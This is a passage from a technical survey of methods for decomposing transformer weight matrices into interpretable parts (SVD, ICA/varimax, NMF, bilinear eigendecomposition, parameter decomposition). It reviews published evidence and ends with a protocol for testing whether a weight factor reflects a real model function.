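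The count of one to four can be misleading, because the terms can cancel. If three terms are +3 and a fourth is −8, the total is 1, and any one of the positive terms is enough to reach it. Franco and colleagues also used a measure without this problem, the square of the terms' average size divided by the average of their squares. It equals 1 when all the terms are the same size and 1/n when only one of n terms is non-zero. It also fell during training, but not when they randomly rotated the singular vectors.

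That comparison rules out the sizes of the singular values as the explanation. But rotating the singular vectors produces a different matrix, so the control is a random head with the same singular values. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SVD describes the real head better than ICA would.

### The case against singular vectors

SVD's directions are unstable when two singular values are close. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the two axes. Adding 0.01 to each of the zeros turns the vectors by 32 degrees. With singular values of 2 and 1, the same change would turn them by about half a degree. A small amount of further training could therefore change the apparent meaning of two parts while hardly affecting what they do together.

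Orthogonality can cause mixing even when the singular values are far apart. Suppose a matrix has two equally strong parts that write to different outputs but read directions 60 degrees apart:

W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.87]]

The singular values differ (about 1.22 and 0.71), so SVD gives a definite answer. Its first part writes equally to both outputs and its second writes to them with opposite signs, so each is an equal mixture of the two original parts. The same happens at any angle other than 90 degrees, even when the overlap is slight. Training moved the important features apart in Franco and colleagues' small model, but a feature in a large model may have to serve many heads and neurons at once.

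Manvi and Tajreen tried to improve SVD by cutting a matrix into blocks of columns, or tiles, and running SVD on each. For the matrices that write to the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B, their default was to use tiles of 512 columns and take two parts from each. They measured how much of a layer's output on 16,384 tokens lay along each part's write direction, compared with a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, tiled SVD scored 0.122 on average and ordinary SVD scored 0.015.

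This comparison is unfair to ordinary SVD. The MLP matrix has 9,216 columns, which gives 18 tiles and 36 parts. Since the write directions from ordinary SVD are orthogonal, their shares of the output can't sum to more than 1, so 36 of them can't average more than 0.028. Tiled SVD exceeded this limit, which is possible only if its directions overlap. Different tiles may mostly have produced the same few directions. In line with this, Manvi and Tajreen found that taking more parts per tile mainly added redundancy.

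The tiles are also arbitrary in an MLP, because each column belongs to a neuron and reordering the neurons doesn't change the model. All 182 matrices passed the study's tests, but the procedure tried several settings and kept the best passing result for each matrix. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that the parts have readable meanings.

### Rotating singular vectors turns SVD into ICA

A better remedy is to keep the space that SVD finds and choose new directions within it. As shown earlier, multiplying U by a rotation R and adjusting the other side to match leaves the matrix unchanged. Psychologists have long rotated factors to make test results easier to interpret. Their most popular rule, varimax, was published in 1958. When the columns of U are orthonormal, varimax chooses the R that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of UR. This favours columns with a few large entries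 and many near zero.

In the example above, the columns of U are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the fourth powers of their entries add up to 1. Rotating the columns by 45 degrees gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which raises the sum to 2. The vectors on the other side then become the original read directions, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and are no longer at right angles.

Varimax is a form of ICA. If each row of U is a sample and the data are centred, U is already white apart from its scale, and varimax finds the rotation with the highest total excess kurtosis. Unlike ICA that maximises absolute kurtosis, it favours only heavy-tailed components.

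Rohe and Zeng (2020) proved in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that, with unlimited samples, varimax recovers the true factors if they are independent and heavy-tailed. They also proved that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has heavy enough tails, so varimax suits sparse factors if they are also independent.

The main example in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* is a table of 300,000 newspaper articles and 102,660 words, not neural network weights. The paper discards 12 of the first 50 principal components because a few articles dominate them. This problem is likely to be worse for weights, which provide far fewer samples. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size that is enough for k factors with excess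 kurtosis e, which grows as the larger of k/e² and k²/e, ignoring logarithms. Factors that are close to Gaussian therefore need many more samples.

Rohe and Zeng also rotate both sides of the matrix, giving W ≈ ZBYᵀ. Both Z and Y can then be sparse, but B usually isn't diagonal, so a read direction is no longer paired with a single write direction. For an attention head with 64 parts, B would have 4,096 entries to interpret. As with ICA, the rows of Z and Y should be neurons or tokens, not residual stream coordinates.

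### Using contrasting examples

Rotation changes which directions a method selects, but the selection still doesn't depend on how the model uses them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use data to choose the directions. To find where a head represents a feature, they pair each query with one key that matches it on that feature and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. They average the product qkᵀ of the query and key vectors over the matching pairs and over the mismatched pairs, then run SVD on the difference between the two averages.

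In an artificial task with two hidden variables, the method found the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the variables shared dimensions and the method no longer separated them cleanly. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the dimensions of both variables moved all the attention from the original token to a new target, while swapping their coordinates in random dimensions had much less effect.

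A variable in this task could take up several dimensions, so one singular vector might capture only part of it. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The method's main limitation is that the researcher must name the feature in advance, so it can't find functions nobody has thought of.

### Exact parts for bilinear MLPs

A different approach is to change the model so that its weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied gated MLPs without the nonlinear function σ. Each neuron simply multiplies two dot products, (w·x)(v·x). The amount that the whole layer writes in any chosen output direction is then xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ gives

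xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

This formula is exact for every input and has no interactions between parts. By contrast, factoring the input weights of an ordinary MLP does not show what happens after the nonlinearity.

In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. Separately trained models learned similar eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues also analysed a classifier with a known hidden rule, which labels an image by its similarity to one particular "1" or to the negative of that "1". Without using any images, they found a single eigenvector that computed this rule.

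An exact formula can still divide a function in an unhelpful way. A neuron that computes x₁x₂ is active only when both inputs are present, but its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix must be orthogonal, so the eigendecomposition splits one simple operation into two parts that partly cancel. The researcher must also choose the output direction. For a small language model, Pearce and colleagues took input and output features from sparse dictionaries trained on activations, and found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

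Bilinear layers perform almost as well as commonly used gated layers, but the exact formula doesn't apply to existing models such as Llama 3, because their layers keep the nonlinearity σ.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary transformer and puts the model's behaviour into the training objective. It began in 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, followed by Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which could handle larger networks. Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to a full language model with a version that they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

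W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the parts leave over. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. A part with importance g can then have its strength set anywhere between g and 1, and the model's predictions should stay almost the same. Training combines five losses:

- a loss for changes in the predictions when the strengths are random
- a loss for the same changes when an optimiser chooses the most damaging strengths
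- a penalty on the total importance of the parts
- an extra penalty on parts that are important on many tokens
- a penalty on the size of Δ.

If two parts write opposite vectors, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does. Because VPD allows any combination of strengths, it has to count both parts as important. VPD still allows subtraction, whereas NMF avoids such pairs by banning negative entries.

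The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD had room for 38,912 parts across its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token. Repeating the training with between half and four times as much room hardly changed the number of parts in use. In NMF, by contrast, the researcher chooses the number of parts.

With all its parts at full strength, the decomposition had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts with non-zero importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

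The adversarial test gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, and 25.3 after 160 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so supposedly unimportant parts can badly damage the predictions in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but these results make it hard to treat the importance estimates as exact.

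Their findings on attention challenge any method that factors one head at a time. Most query and key parts had weights in several of the layer's six heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part were important on almost every token and together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had it, while removing other query parts made no visible difference. The query part also worked with a key part for punctuation to direct attention to earlier sentence and clause boundaries.

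Another query part responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It worked with one key part that responded to "it" and another that responded to "there", "here" and "it", mostly in two of the heads. SVD, NMF or ICA on a single head's QK matrix would find at most a piece of such a mechanism. Stacking all the heads' query weights before factoring them would avoid this limit.

VPD doesn't remove sign ambiguity. Some decompositions contained parts with two unrelated roles, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. The penalty on frequent use is meant to split such parts.

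### What NMF and ICA have to beat

| Method | Data needed to find parts | Constraint on parts | What it optimises | Causal evidence in transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | Orthogonal on both sides | Squared error | Removing or scaling single parts changes attention in GPT-2 Small |
| SVD with trained masks | Prompts for one task | Same as SVD | Same predictions with few parts | Most parts can be removed, with some loss of accuracy |
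| Tiled SVD | None for most matrices | Orthogonal within each tile | Squared error within each tile | Adding write directions shifts token scores roughly as expected in later layers |
| NMF | None | No negative entries | Usually squared error | None for weights |
| ICA, including varimax | None | Uncorrelated strengths across samples | Distance from a Gaussian, or heavy tails | None for weight matrices |
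| ROTATE | None | Close to one neuron's weights | Kurtosis across the vocabulary | Removing channels changes activations and text, partly by construction |
| Contrastive covariance | Matched examples of a chosen feature | Orthogonal within each feature | Fit to the difference between matching and mismatched pairs | Swapping dimensions moves attention in a small trained head |
| Bilinear eigendecomposition | None, given an output direction | Orthogonal | Nothing, since it is exact | Mainly from image models |
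| VPD | A large body of text | One read and one write direction each; sum to the weights with Δ | Same predictions with few parts, whatever the strength of the rest | Removing one query part reduces attention to recent tokens across heads |

ICA has the strongest case for improving on SVD, because it allows parts to overlap on one side and can separate parts of equal strength. It could be tested on the heads and prompts that Franco and colleagues used, since any factorisation of a QK matrix splits the attention score into a sum of terms. If ICA on the token-expanded matrix needed fewer large terms than SVD, that would be evidence in favour of its directions. NMF has a weaker case, because it requires distorting the signs of the matrix entries first.

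Matching VPD would be harder. Researchers could keep the NMF or ICA factors fixed, train only the network that estimates importance, and compare the resulting losses with VPD's at the same number of active parts. Because NMF and ICA take far less computing, they wouldn't have to beat VPD, but they would need to do clearly better than SVD on the same test.

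## When a factor in the weights counts as a function of the model

Suppose that NMF or ICA returns a weight factor that reads royal titles and promotes words about palaces. To conclude that the model has a function for royalty, a researcher needs five premises:

1. The matrix is a sum of meaningful parts.
2. The statistical rule, such as non-negativity or independence, selects those parts.
3. The answer is unique and stable.
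4. The part matters on inputs that the model receives.
5. Other layers and nonlinear steps do not change the part's role.

A factorisation of one weight matrix can't test the last two, because it uses neither the model's inputs nor its other layers.

### Meaningful parts and the rule that selects them

Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts, so the first premise is a substantive claim only if each part does something recognisable. The simplest candidates are individual entries. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested them by setting one MLP weight at a time to zero and recording where in a text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of all tokens. Restoring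 the weight only where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75% of the rise in loss, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%.

Two of the four models were weight-sparse transformers, trained so that about 98–99% of their weights are zero. In these sparse models, 12–31% of the weights had a single short description. Under a stricter test, which required reliable scores on ten new samples of text, the figures were 15.0% and 9.6% for the two sparse models and 1.5% and 0.4% for the two dense models. By this test, individual weights are almost never meaningful parts of a dense model, although the descriptions could only refer to nearby tokens. This result is a reason to look for larger meaningful parts, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

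Even if meaningful parts exist, a method can fit the data well and still miss them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. One type recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The types differ in how they enforce sparsity, so this choice greatly affected how many directions were recovered, even though it barely changed the fit.

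Researchers could test both NMF and ICA by planting known factors in an artificial matrix with the shape and covariance of a real layer. Recovering those factors would show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not that trained weights satisfy those assumptions.

For activations, some evidence suggests that ICA's rule picks out real structure. Liu and Han found that the ICA components of three models are much less Gaussian than random directions, and less Gaussian than the directions that public SAEs learned. With a million samples per layer, chance is unlikely to explain this. The same comparison on one layer of GPT-2 Small's MLP input weights would mean very little, because ICA can reach an excess kurtosis of about 190 in pure noise of that shape.

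### When several answers fit

The uniqueness theorems for NMF and ICA hold only under conditions that trained weights may not meet. If a weight matrix has several exact factorisations, we can't distinguish them by running the unmodified model, because they all multiply out to the same matrix and so give the same output on every input. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, 0]], for example, has more than one exact NMF. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations in such cases, rather than an arbitrary one.

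Causal experiments don't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that in small networks, several circuits could perfectly reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could perfectly match the same internal computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models and found that more than one subset could be enough to produce the same answer. Such alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence, so a factor's role is probably easier to establish on tasks that the model performs confidently.

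### How much a part contributes on real inputs

For an input x, the part abᵀ adds the vector a(b·x) to the matrix's output. The average squared length of this contribution is

E‖a(b·x)‖² = ‖a‖² E[bᵀxxᵀb] = ‖a‖² bᵀCb

where C = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. C depends on the text and on all the earlier layers, so the weights of one matrix don't reveal it.

A factor that is large in the weights can contribute little to the output. For example, a matrix might have two parts with strengths 3 and 1. The stronger part reads an input coordinate with variance 0.01, the weaker part reads one with variance 4, and both coordinates have mean zero. The parts contribute 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 and 1² × 4 = 4 to the output variance. The stronger part accounts for 90% of the squared weights but only about 2% of the output variance.

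Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, give the general form. For inputs stacked as the columns of X, and C = XXᵀ, replacing W with W′ causes a squared output error of

‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ)

If W′ leaves out several parts, the error is the sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)(bᵢᵀCbⱼ) over all pairs of removed parts, including each part paired with itself. For SVD, the write vectors are at right angles, so the terms for different parts are zero and the total error is the sum of the parts' individual errors. The same is true of ICA on MLP input weights with neurons as samples, because its coefficients are uncorrelated across neurons. NMF's parts can overlap, and the terms for different parts can be negative because the inputs have negative entries. Two NMF parts can therefore cancel on real inputs even though neither contains a negative weight.

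Compression experiments show how large the effect of C can be. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reduced the size of LLaMA-7B by 20% by keeping only the strongest SVD parts of its matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix keeps about 1,638 of its 4,096 parts. When they chose the parts from the weights alone, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 20,061. (Perplexity measures prediction error, and guessing evenly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens would give 32,000.) When they first multiplied W by a matrix S with SSᵀ = C, so that the SVD took the inputs into account, perplexity rose only to 7.94.

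Wang and colleagues estimated C from the same collection of articles they used for this test, but the gap was almost as wide on a collection of web pages, at 18,800 against 15.84. Ignoring the inputs did less damage to larger models. Plain SVD gave a perplexity of 946 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and 11.27 for the 65-billion-parameter one. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) still counts the input-weighted method among the strongest SVD-based compressors. These results show that a part's strength in the weights can be a very poor guide to its effect, though they don't show which parts are meaningful.

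Weighting W_in by the inputs changes the components that SVD finds. It would not change the sources that ICA finds when neurons are the samples and it keeps a full set of components, because multiplying by S is an invertible change to the mixed coordinates. The inputs can therefore change only how ICA's factors rank.

An average can also hide rare functions. Suppose a part with ‖a‖ = 1 reads a direction b, and b·x is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.01, smaller than either part in the example above, but on that one token it dominates both. If b·x is instead nearly the same for every token, the average contribution can be large even though the part acts as a constant offset and doesn't distinguish between tokens. Using the covariance of the inputs instead of C leaves out such offsets.

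### Interference between weights

Even meaningful features can have meaningless connections between them. Suppose three features share two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart, and a layer only has to pass each feature on. This takes three connections, one per feature, but each feature also has a connection of strength cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the other two, only because the features share too few dimensions. Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

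In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They described its MLP with a transcoder that had 4,096 features, then calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

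They scored these in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a virtual weight changes the predicted probabilities:

½ E[dᵀFd], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p lists the predicted probabilities and d lists the amount the virtual weight adds to each token's score. Like ‖a‖²bᵀCb, this is an average over real inputs, but it measures the effect on the model's final output instead of on the output of one matrix. If a virtual weight adds δ to the score of a single token with probability q, the formula gives ½δ²q(1 − q). Adding 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.00001 gives about 0.00005, while adding 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.2 gives 0.08. The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the virtual weight is absent, so harmful weights have negative scores.

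The model splits "ACETYLCHOLINE" so that the final token, "E", follows the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "E" came second, after "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

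Large virtual weights were not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on fragments of Chinese characters, which were helpful. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic script.

Most virtual weights had little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. However, the remaining model was still too large to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. About half of all useless weights would also score above zero by chance, but many of the scores were clearly positive even after allowing for sampling error. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which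 is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

These results suggest caution in applying NMF and ICA to weights, because both methods depend on the size of the entries. A least-squares fit to the connections from "IN" would favour matching "utions" over "E". The token-space matrices that Elhelo and Geva compute for attention heads are also products that pass through the residual stream, so they may contain similar entries.

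But Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would be much sparser in a better basis, for example one that grouped tokens by language or part of speech. Factorising the virtual weights could find such groups, particularly if the fit gave more weight to effective connections.

### Nonlinear steps and other layers

A part that contributes a lot to one matrix's output may still have no effect on the next step, because its effect depends on the rest of the input to that step. Suppose σ is ReLU and a part of W_in adds 2 to a neuron's input. If the rest of the input is −5, the neuron outputs zero with or without the part. If the rest is 5, the part raises the output by 2.

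Softmax turns a head's attention scores into attention weights, and adding the same amount to every position's score leaves those weights unchanged. A part abᵀ of a QK matrix adds (a·x_i)(b·x_j) to the score between positions i and j. If b·x_j is the same for every position j that i can attend to, the part has no effect on attention from i, however large it is.

Other paths can also cancel a part. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model fires mainly on newline tokens, but its largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions in the text. The attention path also carries position information to this feature, and the two position contributions almost exactly offset each other. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needed to fire. In practice, the direct path stopped the feature from firing on other kinds of whitespace, while attention signalled when the surrounding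 text was a suitable block of code. Factorising the direct path alone could easily suggest that the feature detects position.

A part can even make the model worse. Abbasi and colleagues use the gradient of the loss and the size of a singular part to predict how removing that part will change the loss. For some parts the predicted change is negative, so the model should improve without them. The prediction is a first-order estimate, so it becomes less reliable when the part is large or when many parts are removed at once.

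Theory also limits what one matrix can reveal. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) show that setting some weights to zero in a large transformer with random weights can make it imitate any transformer of a certain smaller size. Only some layers need to carry out the smaller model's computation. The rest pass their input on almost unchanged, and they can be anywhere in the network. So for any matrix a researcher inspects, there are two versions of the large model that share that matrix exactly but compute different functions.

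The theorem concerns what is possible, not what training typically produces. It also concerns the function of the whole model, so it doesn't rule out narrower claims, such as the claim that a part makes a head attend from verbs to pronouns.

Wen and colleagues found that training can produce very different solutions to the same task. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, using 40 random starting points for each design, and all the models were at least 97% accurate. The average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer's output to contain only the type and depth of each bracket, the difference fell to 0.24. However, they compared attention patterns, not weights, and when models solve a task differently, each model's weights can still correctly describe its own solution.

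When it runs, a model does use some of the strong connections found by inspecting its weights. In one example in *Circuit Insights* (2025), two of the strongest connections into a feature, calculated from weights alone, also appeared when the researchers traced the model's computation on the prompt "The team completed all". A single prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Why readable labels are not enough

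A readable label describes what a factor's strongest examples have in common, and factors can have such labels even when a model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and variance of each original matrix. They trained SAEs on the activations, used a language model to describe the resulting features, and measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained weights were similar. The scores fell close to chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

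A random network can therefore produce describable features as long as it gives each token a consistent vector. These features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those in trained models, didn't become more complex in later layers. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models, so labels have some value, but a high average score doesn't show much about what training added.

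ICA may be especially prone to this problem because it searches for the least Gaussian directions. Liu and Han found that these directions tend to need the least surrounding text to activate, which makes them easier to explain from their top examples. The labels are therefore readable partly because of how ICA selects directions, whether or not the model uses those directions.

Other common tests can be almost as lenient. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some of the components were random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One version was less random than it sounds, because its directions could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. This allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction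 at right angles to the start. Even so, all of these tests are weak evidence unless the same study also reports scores for a random baseline.

Researchers often label weight factors by projecting them onto the vocabulary. As with ROTATE's channels, the label may describe the unembedding matrix instead of the matrix they factored.

### A test protocol

The tests below start with the one that needs the least compute. The first two can use the weights alone, so they can rule out many factors before anyone runs the model.

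| Test | Premise it addresses | Result that counts against a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds | The answer is unique and stable | Other runs contain no close match |
| Shuffled and random weights | The matrix has meaningful parts | Matrices without learned structure give equally good factors |
| SVD at equal rank | The rule selects the right parts | SVD's parts do equally well |
| Ablation against parts of equal size | The part matters on real inputs | Other parts of the same size have the same effect |
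| Prediction on held-out text | The part keeps its role in the running model | Its description fails on new text |

To test whether factors are stable, the researcher runs the factorisation from many random starting points and matches factors across runs by both their read and write directions. SVD passes this test automatically because it has no random start, so passing doesn't show that a factor is meaningful. To check for spurious spikes, the researcher can leave out a neuron that uses a factor far more than any other neuron does, then run the method again. A factor that merely repeats that neuron's weights will disappear.

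The best way to randomise weights for a control depends on the method. For ICA on MLP input weights, the researcher can multiply W_in by a random 3,072 × 3,072 rotation on the neuron side. This scrambles the individual neurons but leaves the singular values and SVD's read directions unchanged. If ICA does better on the real matrix, the advantage must come from how the weights are divided among neurons. For NMF, shuffling the entries within each column keeps their sizes but breaks up the combinations that a factor is supposed to capture. Comparing the model with an early checkpoint also shows how much of the structure came from later training.

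*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such tests need few random draws. With 20 random matrices, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But a factorisation may return 768 factors, and if each has a 5% chance of passing, about 38 will pass by chance. The researcher can avoid this by recording only the best score from each random matrix and keeping only the factors of the real matrix that beat all 20 scores.

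When NMF or ICA is compared with SVD, both methods should use the same number of parts. Comparing their overall error is unfair to NMF and ICA, because Abbasi and colleagues prove that the SVD of WS gives the smallest possible output error for any given number of parts. The methods should instead be compared on their individual parts, for example on how few of them account for the output on a typical token, or on how well each one does in the ablation and text tests.

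An ablation test should compare the factor with other parts of the model that have the same ‖a‖²bᵀCb, because a control matched only on the size of its weights may read a direction that hardly varies. This comparison tests whether later layers are unusually sensitive to the factor. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) instead adjusts each intervention until it changes the model's predictions by a set amount, then checks whether the change makes sense. Matching on the change in predictions tests whether the factor's effect is more specific than that of a random direction. The controls should come from the trained model, since a model with random weights predicts so badly that removing part of it reveals little.

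The result also depends on how a part is removed. Suppose b·x varies between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero removes a large constant that later layers may depend on, while replacing it with its average of 10 removes only the variation. Resampling, which substitutes the value from another text, also keeps it in its usual range. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and resampling them led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Calling a factor "necessary" or "unnecessary" is too simple if its importance depends on the method of removal.

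A null result is not conclusive either, because networks often contain backups. If two parts can each do the same job, removing just one changes nothing, so researchers have to remove both to see what they do.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure for testing descriptions of single weights on held-out text would also work for factors. The researcher uses one set of texts to write a rule for when the part matters, removes the part, and then restores it only where the rule applies in new texts. On the text used to write the rules, 12.0% of the weights in Pythia-70m, a small dense model, appeared to have a good description. Testing on one new sample of text cut this to 5.0%, and requiring reliable scores on ten samples cut it to 0.4%. For one of the sparse models, the rate fell proportionally much less, from 37.3% to 35.3% and then 15.0%.

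The rules must also be flexible enough to express the function. One weight in a sparse model helps it avoid closing a quotation too early. The best rule that referred only to the current token scored −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75, but allowing the rule to refer to the previous eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. A factor that fails may therefore have a function that the available rules can't express.

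Such rules cover when a part matters, but not what it does. To test the royalty factor fully, the researcher would also have to predict which tokens become less likely without it, and check that prediction on text not used to find or label the factor. Swapping the predictions between factors is a simple control, since a specific prediction should fit its own factor much better than the others.
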